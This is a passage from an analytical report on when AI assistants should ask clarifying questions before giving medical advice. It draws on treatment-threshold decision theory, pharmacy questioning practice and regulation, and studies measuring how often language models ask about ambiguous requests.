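
The formula so far applies only if everyone who is asked a question stays to answer it. Some users may instead leave, take the usual dose anyway, and lose a further 5 points because they never got an answer. When *p* is 5%, the loss from asking starts at 3 and rises by 1.4 for every 10% of users who leave. Once about 18% leave, the conditional answer is better than asking.

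A reply that contains both the question and the conditions protects some of the users who leave without answering. If a fifth of users ignore the question but see the conditions, the expected loss is about 4.3, compared with 5.8 for the question alone. But more users may ignore the question when the reply already gives them a dose. If half of users do, the combined reply is no better than the conditional answer.

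### Treatment thresholds

Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a rule for this in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). If treatment brings a benefit *B* to patients who have the disease and a harm *H* to those who don't, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above H/(B + H). A doctor can therefore be right to treat a disease that the patient probably doesn't have, as long as the treatment is mild and the disease is serious.

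An assistant can do the equivalent of treating everyone by answering as if the decisive fact applied, for example by telling every user to avoid ibuprofen until they have spoken to a pharmacist. Suppose a user who isn't pregnant loses 20 points to pain and wasted time under this policy, and a user who is pregnant is spared the full 200. The threshold is then 20/220, or about 9%, so an assistant that couldn't ask should give the cautious advice to anyone whose chance of being pregnant is higher than that.

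In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result wouldn't change the plan. Testing is worthwhile only between the two.

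Their formulas also include false alarms, which the three-way comparison left out. For example, a user might say "yes, a heart tablet", and the assistant might wrongly take it for a blood thinner. If 5% of unaffected users get a false alarm and each lose the same 20 points, the assistant should ask when *p* is between about 1.7% and 44%. If the assistant can also give the conditional answer, the lower limit rises to about 3%, assuming nobody misreads the conditions and worries needlessly.

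It is easy to forget the upper threshold, above which an assumption is likely enough that the assistant should act on it without asking. If a user writes that her midwife has told her to keep active, the assistant should answer as though she is pregnant, and state that assumption in case she is asking for someone else.

### Software that estimates when to ask

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read an email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It did nothing if the chance was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high. LookOut also learned how long people took to read messages so that it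 could wait for a suitable moment. An assistant can therefore reduce the burden of a question through timing and wording.

Both thresholds should be lower for a medical assistant than for LookOut, which asked when it was unsure. A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm because a user who didn't want a meeting could see the unwanted calendar entry and close it, so the program could act when it was fairly confident. A wrong guess about pregnancy is much more harmful and harder to notice. An assistant that asked only when the odds were close to even would never ask about a 4% chance of pregnancy.

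Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III taught a neural network to choose among questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). They collected about 77,000 posts from technical help forums in which another user had asked for a missing detail and the author had supplied it. For a new post, their system took candidate questions from similar posts and scored each question *q* by summing over its possible answers *a*:

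value(q) = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

*P* is the chance of getting that answer, and *U* is how useful the post would be with the answer added. In their example, someone needs help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because every likely answer helps. Asking about the wifi card is useless whatever the answer. Asking whether the person has a specific version on a specific kind of processor would help if the answer were "yes", but the answer will probably be "no".

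"Are you pregnant?" resembles that last question, since the usual answer is "no", which barely changes the advice. It scores well only if *U* reflects how much harm a rare "yes" would prevent. Rao and Daumé didn't need *U* to reflect this because they were measuring how complete a forum post was. A system trained on the questions people usually ask will also omit the ones they usually leave out.

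### Objections to the calculation

A rough estimate of the probabilities is often enough, which partly answers the common complaint that nobody knows them. With the numbers in the table, asking is the best response whether the chance of pregnancy is 4% or 8%. When *p* is close to a threshold, the two best responses have nearly the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one adds little to the expected loss.

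*H* and *c* are harder to settle because they fall on different people. The user suffers the injury, while the developer loses customers if users find the questions annoying. A developer can count the people who leave after a question but will seldom hear about a bleed, so a developer that relies on its own data will probably give too much weight to *c*. Estimates of *H* therefore need to come from medical evidence.

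A model also probably cannot make these estimates well during a conversation. The developer could make them in advance and give the model a rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends written rules on the similar grounds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and that specific guidance replaces many separate judgments and makes the model's behaviour more predictable.

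The formula also can't include a fact the assistant hasn't thought of. It can give the value of asking about asthma only if the assistant has already considered asthma. The assistant can ask an open question, such as "Do you have any health conditions, or take anything regularly?", but the user then has to guess what counts. Current models also know enough to go through the known reasons to avoid a drug before answering. Some dangers will still be missing from the list, and each omission makes assuming without asking look safer than it is.

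If the possible harm *H* is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies a question. But there are hundreds of such chances, and an assistant that asked about all of them would never get to the answer. It needs to limit the total burden of its questions by asking only about the few facts with the highest value and covering the others in a conditional answer or leaving them out.

In the other direction, adding up small annoyances can justify leaving people to be hurt. If *p* is 0.2% across a million requests, asking every time would catch 1,800 of the 2,000 affected users and prevent 360,000 points of harm. But it would also cause two million points of annoyance, so by the formula the assistant should not ask. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this sort of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving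 painful electric shocks during a football match, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thought the station should interrupt it, however many viewers are watching.

A defender of the formula can reply that people often accept small risks for convenience, and that a user who didn't know whether the fact applied to her would choose the response with the lowest expected loss. This argument works fairly well for undiagnosed kidney disease but badly for pregnancy, because most pregnant users know they are pregnant and would gladly put up with a question if they knew why it mattered.

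### OpenAI's rule

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", which is roughly an informal comparison of *pH* and *c*. When a question is trivial, it may be better for the assistant to assume an answer and let the user correct it. The chance of an irreversible mistake, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse, is a reason to ask. The general preference for attempting an answer makes sense for most requests because most wrong guesses do little harm.

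In one of OpenAI's examples, the user doesn't say which Rochester they mean. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user loses a few seconds and will almost certainly notice, because they know which city they meant. A guess about which team a user means by "the Giants" is more likely to be wrong, so OpenAI wants the assistant to ask or to cover the possible teams, unless it remembers that the user supports San Francisco. When the label on a pill bottle is too blurry to read, a guess is likely to be wrong and could be dangerous, but OpenAI also rejects a flat "I can't answer that."

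None of these examples has a default that is probably right but dangerous if wrong. A model that learned from them might well treat the ibuprofen request like the Rochester one because the usual case is so likely, even though the user asking about ibuprofen is much less able to spot a wrong guess.

Another part of the document ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An adult dose given without qualification is a confident right answer for most users but a confident wrong one for a few, so applying the ranking requires at least rough estimates of *p* and *H*. OpenAI also asks for more explicit uncertainty when the stakes are high, which would favour at least a conditional answer. Both passages are guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and context alone can override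 them.

How disruptive a question is also depends on who is there to answer it. In one OpenAI example, a developer wants only translated code in the output, and asking where the code will run counts as a violation. OpenAI's prompting advice also varies. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) includes a sample instruction telling agents on long tasks not to stop to check an assumption, but to pick the most reasonable one, carry on and report it afterwards. Its *GPT-5.2 prompting guide* (2025) suggests that when a question is ambiguous or underspecified, the model should ask up to three precise questions or set out two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. The first approach suits work that the user can inspect and undo, but it would be a poor instruction for an assistant that recommends doses.

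OpenAI has changed the Model Spec's section on clarifying questions. In the first version, from 2024, the heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By October 2025 the heading also covered considering uncertainty and stating assumptions, so the model had more options than asking or not asking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 18, 2026 update mention clearer guidance on false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". They mention no change to the rule on clarifying questions, though they refer to some other small edits.

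A larger revision followed on October 29, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the different readings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

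Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older examples have much the same weakness on ibuprofen. Mowshowitz also reports that models should work remembered details into a reply silently or naturally when possible. That is fine for a favourite baseball team, but a detail about pregnancy from last year may be out of date, and users can't correct it if they can't see that the assistant relied on it.

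The release notes also suggest that OpenAI takes the drawbacks of caution seriously. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking partly for needing less back and forth. Users probably welcomed both changes. But a caveat about pregnancy is essential for a few of the people who ask about ibuprofen, and a developer that removes caveats because most readers don't need them could easily remove that one too.

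### What the Model Spec Evals measure

A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and accepts that training can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI published to measure the gap between the document and its models' behaviour. They use 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance. A reply passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

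Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the results. OpenAI has released others since, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. The comparison between models is more informative and gives some reason to think that newer models follow the document as a whole better than GPT-4o did.

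The results are much less informative about clarifying questions. Guo and Wolfe report scores overall and by section, with no separate figure for this rule. Such a figure would be weak evidence, because there are fewer than three prompts per point on average, and a model that followed a rule only half the time would pass three prompts in a row one time in eight. The prompts are also text-only, so they can't include the blurry pill bottle, and they mostly concern simple everyday situations.

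The tests also grade only one reply at a time. Unlike the grader in *Safe for Whom?*, OpenAI's grader has no profile of the user, so it could easily pass a reply that recommends an ordinary adult dose of ibuprofen to a pregnant user, unless the note on compliance mentioned pregnancy.

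## What clinicians and other advisers must ask before they advise

A must-ask list is a fixed set of questions that a professional asks before advising, however unlikely a worrying answer is. Pharmacists have lists that largely settle what to ask, so they don't estimate each customer's chance of being pregnant before deciding whether to ask about it. Doctors, poison centres, ambulance dispatchers, financial advisers and insurers have similar lists. Developers of AI assistants could borrow from them, although studies of pharmacies show that staff who have learned a list often don't use it.

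### What a doctor must know before recommending a medicine

The General Medical Council's *Deciding if it is safe to propose, prescribe or provide medicines* requires UK doctors to have or take a patient's history before prescribing. The history must cover at least the patient's past bad reactions to medicines, other medical conditions, and other current or recent medicines, including herbal remedies, illegal drugs and anything bought online. A doctor who needs more information to choose between treatments must ask for it before recommending one.

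This history would reveal most of the facts that determine how to answer the ibuprofen request. Asking about past reactions could reveal an asthma attack after aspirin, and asking about conditions could reveal kidney disease, liver disease or an ulcer. Age, weight and pregnancy are not separate items in the history, but the General Medical Council also requires "adequate knowledge of the patient's health". A doctor who didn't know whether the patient was a small child or pregnant could hardly claim to have that.

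An assistant would do better to ask about "any other painkillers, including ones you bought without a prescription" than about other medicines in general. Customers often don't realise that Nurofen (ibuprofen) and Voltaren (diclofenac) are the same type of drug, and someone who regards Voltaren as a treatment for a bad knee may answer "no" to the general question. *Double-Dosing and Other Dangers with Non-Prescription Medicines* reports a survey in which 93 pharmacists, more than a third of those who responded, mentioned stopping customers from taking two anti-inflammatory painkillers at once. Some said it was a common problem.

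Doctors can also check what the patient says against the medical record, if the patient agrees. If the patient refuses, the doctor may still prescribe but must be able to justify doing so without that information. The rule therefore requires doctors to ask, but lets them judge how to proceed when the information is incomplete.

### Mnemonics and red flags

Many pharmacy staff in Britain use a mnemonic, WWHAM, when a customer wants to buy a medicine without a prescription. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* spells out the five questions:

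- Who will take the medicine?
- What symptoms do they have?
- How long have they had them?
- Action: what have they already tried?
- Medications: what else do they take?

The first question matters because people often buy medicines for someone else. For the ibuprofen request, it would reveal that the patient is four years old, and the last question would reveal the blood thinner. But none of the five questions is directly about kidney disease or pregnancy, so an assistant that only copied WWHAM would often miss both.

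Longer mnemonics fill some of the gaps. Pharmacy students also learn QuEST/SCHOLAR-MAC, whose last three letters stand for medications, allergies and conditions. *Enhancing Self-Care Consultation Skills in Pharmacy Education* (2026), a review of teaching software, notes that staff may need to ask further questions specific to the complaint. An AI assistant could have an advantage because it can base its questions on the known reasons to avoid each drug, instead of relying on five questions that have to suit every product.

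The questions about symptoms and their duration are also meant to find out whether the customer should be treating the problem at all. A red flag is a symptom or other detail that suggests a serious illness. For heartburn, red flags include difficulty swallowing, unexplained weight loss, vomiting blood and black stools. For back pain, they include numbness around the genitals or buttocks and new difficulty controlling the bladder or bowels. These can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs urgent hospital treatment.

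Very few people with a sore back have this condition, but a "yes" would change the advice completely. A person who asks how much ibuprofen to take has usually already decided the pain is ordinary. They may not connect a numb patch with their back, or may be embarrassed to mention it. An adviser who checked only whether ibuprofen is safe for them would miss the more serious danger.

### Why an online form may not be enough

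Online pharmacies often collect this information with a questionnaire. The General Pharmaceutical Council's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) says that a questionnaire alone is not enough for prescribing some medicines, such as antibiotics, opioids, lithium, warfarin and weight-loss drugs. For these, the prescriber has to verify the customer's answers independently, for instance by reading their clinical record or contacting their GP. In some cases a conversation with the customer is enough. A prescriber who can't get the information should send the person to a service that can assess them, such as a walk-in centre.

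The rule for weight-loss drugs is stricter. The prescriber must confirm the person's weight, height or body mass index through a video call, a meeting, their records or another health professional. A phone call isn't enough. A customer who wants the drug can probably guess which weight will qualify, so they may give false answers even if the form includes all the right questions.

Forms also make it harder to follow up an unclear reply. The General Medical Council says doctors may need to raise concerns if their employer expects them to prescribe from a questionnaire and gives them no way to talk with the patient. Coroners had criticised online services before the pharmacy guidance changed, according to Chemist+Druggist's *From a lawyer online regulations exactly what has changed*. The Pharmacists' Defence Association, which wanted tougher rules, called the revision a missed opportunity in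 *GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing still does not go far enough* (2025).

A chat assistant can have the two-way conversation that both regulators want, but it usually can't verify what the user says. This is a minor problem when someone with a sore back asks about ibuprofen, because they gain nothing by hiding that they take a blood thinner. It is a serious problem when someone asking about the dose of a weight-loss injection has a reason to exaggerate their weight.

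### The order of questions in an emergency

Before giving advice, an ambulance dispatcher finds out where the patient is and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and tells the caller how to start chest compressions. Most questions about medical history and medicines can wait until after that.

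Dispatchers can safely tell a caller early on to start chest compressions, because almost no answer to the later questions would make that instruction wrong. Compressions seldom seriously injure someone whose heart is still beating, but a few minutes' delay can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

An assistant should ask about pregnancy before it recommends a dose of ibuprofen for back pain. The dose may be unsafe for a pregnant user, and a person with ordinary back pain loses very little by answering one message first. But if the user reports a numb groin and trouble urinating, the assistant should tell them to get emergency care before it asks anything about medicines.

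Poison centres usually need more facts, because the same accident can be harmless or dangerous depending on the dose. Victorian Poisons Information, an Australian service, asks callers what happened, who it happened to, what the person weighs, what the substance was and, for a child, their age. It also suggests bringing the container to the phone, since the strength can matter as much as the amount. For example, if a 12 kg toddler drinks 50 ml of paracetamol liquid containing 24 mg per ml, the dose is 100 mg per kilogram of body weight. The same amount of the stronger liquid for older children, which contains 48 mg per ml, gives a dose of 200 mg per kilogram.

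Some of this work is already automated. Poison Control's *Get help online or by phone* describes webPOISONCONTROL, a US tool that gives advice using rules written by toxicologists. The advice depends on the substance, the amount, the person's age, how the poison entered the body, the symptoms, the time since exposure and, if needed, the person's weight. Its designers limited the tool to unintentional poisonings, so it doesn't have to assess whether a user is considering self-harm. A general assistant can't restrict its users in this way.

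A list of questions that works for most emergencies can still do badly on one kind. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* (2020), a clinical guideline, strongly recommends against using the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a common set of questions for emergency calls, to judge how severe a drug poisoning is over the phone, because the system underestimates severity. The guideline also rejects a score designed for poisonings, which overestimates severity.

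### How often pharmacies ask

Researchers can test whether pharmacy staff ask these questions by sending in simulated patients, who pose as customers with a prepared story and give the important details only if asked. Kunow and Langer (2025), in *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, found that researchers had used the method in at least 52 countries.

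Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues (2026), in *Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies*, sent two pharmacy students to 50 pharmacies in Gothenburg, Sweden. At each one, they asked one staff member for something for a father with heartburn and another for something for a mother with constipation. Both parents had several red flags, so the right advice in all 100 visits was to see a doctor. Only 24 staff members gave that advice immediately. Another 13 recommended seeing a doctor if the medicine didn't help.

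Staff asked about other medicines in 55 visits and about how long the symptoms had lasted in 47. They asked the parent's age in only 20. Four staff members asked about black stools or vomiting, and nobody asked about weight loss. Sweden's certificate course for pharmacy staff, which takes about 17 hours, covers which questions to ask, so those who had taken it should have known to ask them.

Staff who asked more questions gave better advice. The counts below come from the study's cumulative figures:

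| Red-flag questions asked | Staff members | Told the customer immediately that the parent should see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One | 17 | 1 (6%) |
| Two | 38 | 10 (26%) |
| Three | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Four or five | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The last group is small, and nearly half of it still gave the wrong advice. Only four of the 13 staff members who asked about other symptoms immediately recommended a doctor, so many asked a useful question but didn't act on the answer.

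An older Scottish study, *Factors predicting the guideline compliant supply (or non-supply) of non-prescription medicines* (Watson, Bond and colleagues, 2006), found a similar pattern. It analysed visits by ten actors to 60 pharmacies to see whether staff followed guidelines on treatments for vaginal thrush. Staff who covered more of the WWHAM questions were more likely to follow the guidelines, and the question about other medicines was one of those linked to better decisions. The link remained when the researchers allowed for how the customer had made the request.

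Neither study shows that asking more questions *caused* the better advice. Staff who know more about medicines probably ask more questions and understand the answers better. A study in Iran gives some support for this explanation. Dehghan and Dabaghzadeh (2025), in *Practice of community pharmacists regarding dietary supplements in osteoarthritis management*, sent shoppers to all 225 pharmacies in the city of Kerman to ask for an avocado and soybean supplement for their father's knee pain. The father took warfarin, a blood thinner that the supplement can make less effective.

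Only 15 pharmacists asked who would take the supplement, and eight asked about medicines. Seven recognised the danger at this stage, so nearly everyone who asked about medicines probably understood why it mattered. The shoppers then told the other 218 pharmacists about the father and the warfarin. Only 29 of them recognised the interaction, and two looked anything up. Dehghan and Dabaghzadeh take the increase from seven to 29 as evidence that a proper history improves decisions. It does seem to help, but 189 pharmacists missed the interaction even after being told about the warfarin.

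A must-ask list would therefore have helped only a minority of these pharmacists. Current models may have the opposite weakness, since they can usually describe common drug interactions but may not ask whether one applies. If so, a list could help a model more than it would have helped the pharmacists, as long as the model also acts on the answers.

Langer and Kunow (2022), in *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, arranged 168 test visits to the 42 pharmacies in Potsdam. They scored staff on whether they asked six questions and gave three pieces of information, and the median score was three out of nine. Staff asked about other medical conditions in 53% of visits and about how long the headache had lasted in 10%. They sold a medicine every time. The researchers had written a case in which a painkiller was safe, so selling one was the right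 outcome, but staff who asked nothing couldn't have known that.

*The Quality of Counselling for Oral Emergency Contraceptive Pills* (2020) covers 199 visits to German pharmacies. Staff had a median questioning score of five out of nine, reached the maximum in 27.6% of visits, and supplied the appropriate pill in 78.9%. The two studies scored questioning differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, staff may question people more carefully about a medicine that seems unusual or urgent than about ibuprofen, which they sell all day.

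The request also names a product, which seems to discourage questions. Langer and Kunow originally had their simulated patients ask for paracetamol by name. Staff gave so little advice in practice visits that the researchers had the patients describe a headache instead. *A qualitative non-participant observational study of non-prescription counseling in community pharmacies* (2025) found the same thing among real customers in Norway. Staff assessed the customer's needs in 34% of sales of non-prescription medicines. Across all product inquiries, the odds of an assessment were almost nine times as high when a customer described a symptom as when they asked for a specific product. A customer who names a product appears to have already decided, although they may know no more about its risks than anyone else.

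A lack of time doesn't seem to explain the missing questions. Of the ten Swedish staff members who asked no red-flag questions, only two were working in a busy pharmacy. In Norway, busy pharmacies were more likely to assess customers than quiet ones. Dehghan and Dabaghzadeh partly blame the fact that Iranian pharmacists aren't paid for giving advice.

Simulated patients may make pharmacies look somewhat worse than they are, because real customers sometimes volunteer details that an actor holds back. There is good evidence that questions work when staff ask them. *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication* (Bedhomme, Pradeleix and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,366 cases in which French pharmacies intervened after a customer requested a medicine. Ibuprofen was involved most often, in 374 cases, and accounted for 50 of the 158 drug interactions, mostly with blood thinners.

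Talking to the customer helped detect the problem in 95.2% of the French cases, while the pharmaceutical record, which lists medicines dispensed in the past year, helped in only 3.2%. The second figure may be low because pharmacists didn't open the record often. The cases include only problems that staff caught, and about a third were requests for medicines that need a prescription. More than 90% of customers accepted the pharmacist's suggestion rather than insisting on the product they had come in for.

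### Financial advice and insurance

Investment advisers in the UK have a stricter rule than doctors. Suitability rules that came from European Union law require an adviser to learn about the client's knowledge and experience of investing, financial situation and objectives, including how much they could afford to lose and how much risk they are willing to take. An adviser who doesn't get the necessary information must not make a recommendation, even if the client seems to be a typical saver.

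The requirement is weaker when the client chooses a product without advice. If the product is complex, the firm has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience. A client who won't answer can still buy it after the firm warns that it can't judge whether the product is appropriate. For simpler products, such as ordinary shares on a stock exchange, a firm that only carries out the client's order doesn't have to ask. The firm therefore has to ask more when it plays a larger part in the decision or when the product is harder to understand.

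By analogy, an assistant that recommends a dose to a particular person would need the decisive facts first, though a warning might be enough if it only explained how a drug works. A strict rule also has a drawback, because collecting a client's full financial details takes so much time and money that many people with modest savings never get personal advice. Britain's financial regulator has responded by developing "targeted support", in which a firm suggests an option designed for a group of people in similar circumstances. The firm needs enough information to put someone in the right group, but not a complete financial history. An assistant could similarly ask whether a user belongs to any group that should avoid ibuprofen, without collecting a full medical history.

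Insurance law deals more directly with people who leave out information. For most of the twentieth century, a person buying insurance in the UK had to volunteer every fact that would influence a careful insurer, whether or not the insurer had asked. Someone who failed to mention an old illness could lose the whole policy, even if they had honestly thought it was irrelevant. Customers were in effect expected to know which facts insurers cared about.

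The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 ended that duty for consumers. They now have to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, which in practice means answering the insurer's questions carefully and honestly. Whether a consumer took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were. An insurer that doesn't ask about an illness generally can't refuse a claim on the grounds that the customer didn't mention it.

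The consequences also depend on how the customer went wrong. If they took reasonable care but made a mistake, the insurer has to pay. If they were careless and the insurer would have charged a higher premium, it can reduce the payment in proportion. For example, if the customer paid £300 and the correct premium was £400, the insurer can pay only three quarters of the claim. If the misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can treat the policy as void.

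Parliament kept the duty of businesses to volunteer information, but revised it in the Insurance Act 2015. A company insuring its factory usually knows far more about the risks than the insurer does, and often has a broker to help. Both Acts place the burden largely on the party better placed to know which facts matter. When someone asks an assistant about ibuprofen, the assistant is usually better placed than the user to know this.

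The 2012 Act also covers details a customer gave the insurer earlier. If the insurer asks the customer to confirm or correct them, the customer's failure to do so can count as a misrepresentation. An assistant with memory could similarly ask, "You told me in March that you take apixaban. Is that still right?" This takes less time than starting again and is safer than relying on an old detail without checking it.

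### Why professions use fixed lists

An adviser who asks only when something seems wrong will miss people who show no sign of a problem. Most customers who take a blood thinner look like everyone else, and a pharmacist who has served a hundred people without a bad outcome may start to feel that asking about blood thinners is pointless. A must-ask list lets someone with more time and better evidence decide in advance whether the likely harm justifies the burden of asking, and staff then ask everyone.

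Lists also help because patients don't give facts in a convenient order. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Principles of effective history taking when prescribing* explains that patients usually tell their story in their own way, and that structured questions help the prescriber cover everything important. A long account of how someone hurt their back can distract both patient and prescriber from the tablets the patient takes every morning.

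Routine questions may also cause less offence. If a pharmacist asks only some women whether they are pregnant, those women may wonder why they were asked. The pharmacist can avoid this by saying "I ask everyone this before recommending ibuprofen", and an assistant can use the same wording.

The list also lets other people check whether staff followed it. An inspector can easily find out whether a pharmacist asked about other medicines, but would find it much harder to show that the pharmacist used good judgement in deciding not to ask. Developers have the same problem when they test a model. If they require it to establish age, pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines before recommending ibuprofen, they can count how often it does.

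The main disadvantage of a fixed list of questions is that people can go through it without thinking. In Sweden, most of the staff who asked about other symptoms still didn't immediately recommend a doctor, so asking did little to help their customers. Fixed questions can also waste time when the conversation has already answered them. An assistant shouldn't ask a user who writes "I'm a 70-year-old man on apixaban" whether he is pregnant or takes a blood thinner. A sensible list would specify which facts the assistant needs, but let it get them from the conversation or a record when it can.

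A list of questions also has to stay short. If designers add a question after every accident, users will start answering "no" to everything, and the assistant will appear to have taken a careful history when it hasn't.

### Whether an assistant is more like a reference book

One could object that none of these rules should apply to a chatbot, because it is closer to a reference book than to a clinician. Nobody expects to answer questions about pregnancy before looking up ibuprofen in a book. British supermarkets sell small packs of the drug without asking questions and rely on the leaflet in the box. Many people who ask an assistant about doses are nurses, students or carers who only want a number, and questions about their kidneys would annoy them. Pharmacists often don't ask either, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a free chatbot.

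This objection is legally correct, because the General Medical Council's rules bind the professionals on its register and a language model isn't one of them. But the reasons for the rules don't depend on holding a licence or writing a prescription. The Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* also covers doctors who advise patients on buying over-the-counter medicines or give them written information or advice. A doctor who replied to the ibuprofen request by email would still need adequate knowledge of the patient's health. Doctors should also refer patients to the leaflet, but it doesn't replace the information the doctor gives.

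In investment law, the duty to know a client's circumstances depends on what a company is doing at the time. This distinction is more useful than the one between books and clinicians because the same company can both publish general recommendations and advise individual clients. A newspaper can recommend a fund to the general public without knowing anything about its readers, but an adviser who presents the same fund as suitable for one client has to know that client's circumstances.

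An assistant can act as a reference book or as an adviser. If someone asks, "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen on the packet for adults?", it should give the figure. "How much ibuprofen should I take for my back?" is a request for personal advice, so the assistant needs to know who is asking. "How much ibuprofen for back pain?" is less clear. It could come from a student, but it names a complaint as well as a drug, so somebody probably has a sore back and is about to take the tablets. Asking who the tablets are for would settle it, and a student could answer in a few words.

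The comparison with real pharmacists is the strongest part of the objection. If an assistant refused to give a dose until the user had given a perfect medical history, some users would buy the tablets from a supermarket, where nobody would ask them anything. But pharmacies' poor record is a weak reason for an assistant to ask as little as they do. Swedish customers were not advised to see a doctor because pharmacies didn't ask enough questions, and an assistant has no queue of customers and no sale to make.

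## Single-reply tests: do models notice a missing fact and say so?

The simplest way to test whether an AI assistant asks about missing facts is to send it an incomplete request and classify its one reply as an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. The result depends a good deal on these categories, because many replies contain both an answer and a question, and a conditional answer doesn't fit any of the three.

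### Recognising an ambiguous question without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions from the 2020 AmbigQA collection. Of these, 575 are ambiguous and 425 have one clear meaning. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014, and the answer to "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on the country.

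In one task, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they had to answer it, and another model recorded whether the reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Eight of the ten models recognised at least 60% of the ambiguous questions in the judging task. But when the models had to answer those questions, seven gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification more than 5% of the time. The table gives the results for six of the models.

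| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | The same, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
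| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

The first column of figures overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models were right between 51% and 62% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o could partly tell the two kinds apart yet almost never asked for clarification, so there is still a gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. But much of the apparent recognition is a readiness to say "ambiguous" when somebody raises the possibility. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked about clear questions slightly more often than ambiguous ones (5.4% against 4.9%).

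Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but most models then asked for clarification even less often. The same problem could arise with medicines when an assistant searches the web for an ibuprofen dose, because it will find one and the request may then look complete.

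These results are weak evidence of how often current models ask clarifying questions about health. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and a wrong guess about who played Annie wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, so answering without asking may well be the right choice. Su and Cardie's scheme also doesn't distinguish some good replies from other answers. A model that named the lead actress in all three films would have resolved the ambiguity without a question, but its reply would be recorded only as an answer.

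### Telling the model to check

If a model can partly recognise that a fact is missing, an instruction might get it to act on that. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026) offers some evidence for this. It used four fairly small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and a probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the probe detected signs that a request was underspecified, it stopped the model from simply answering. This raised the share of correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points in single-reply tests.

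A one-line instruction to abstain did another 5 to 9 points better. Even with it, the models behaved correctly only 58% to 66% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the result suggests developers should try a plain instruction before anything more elaborate.

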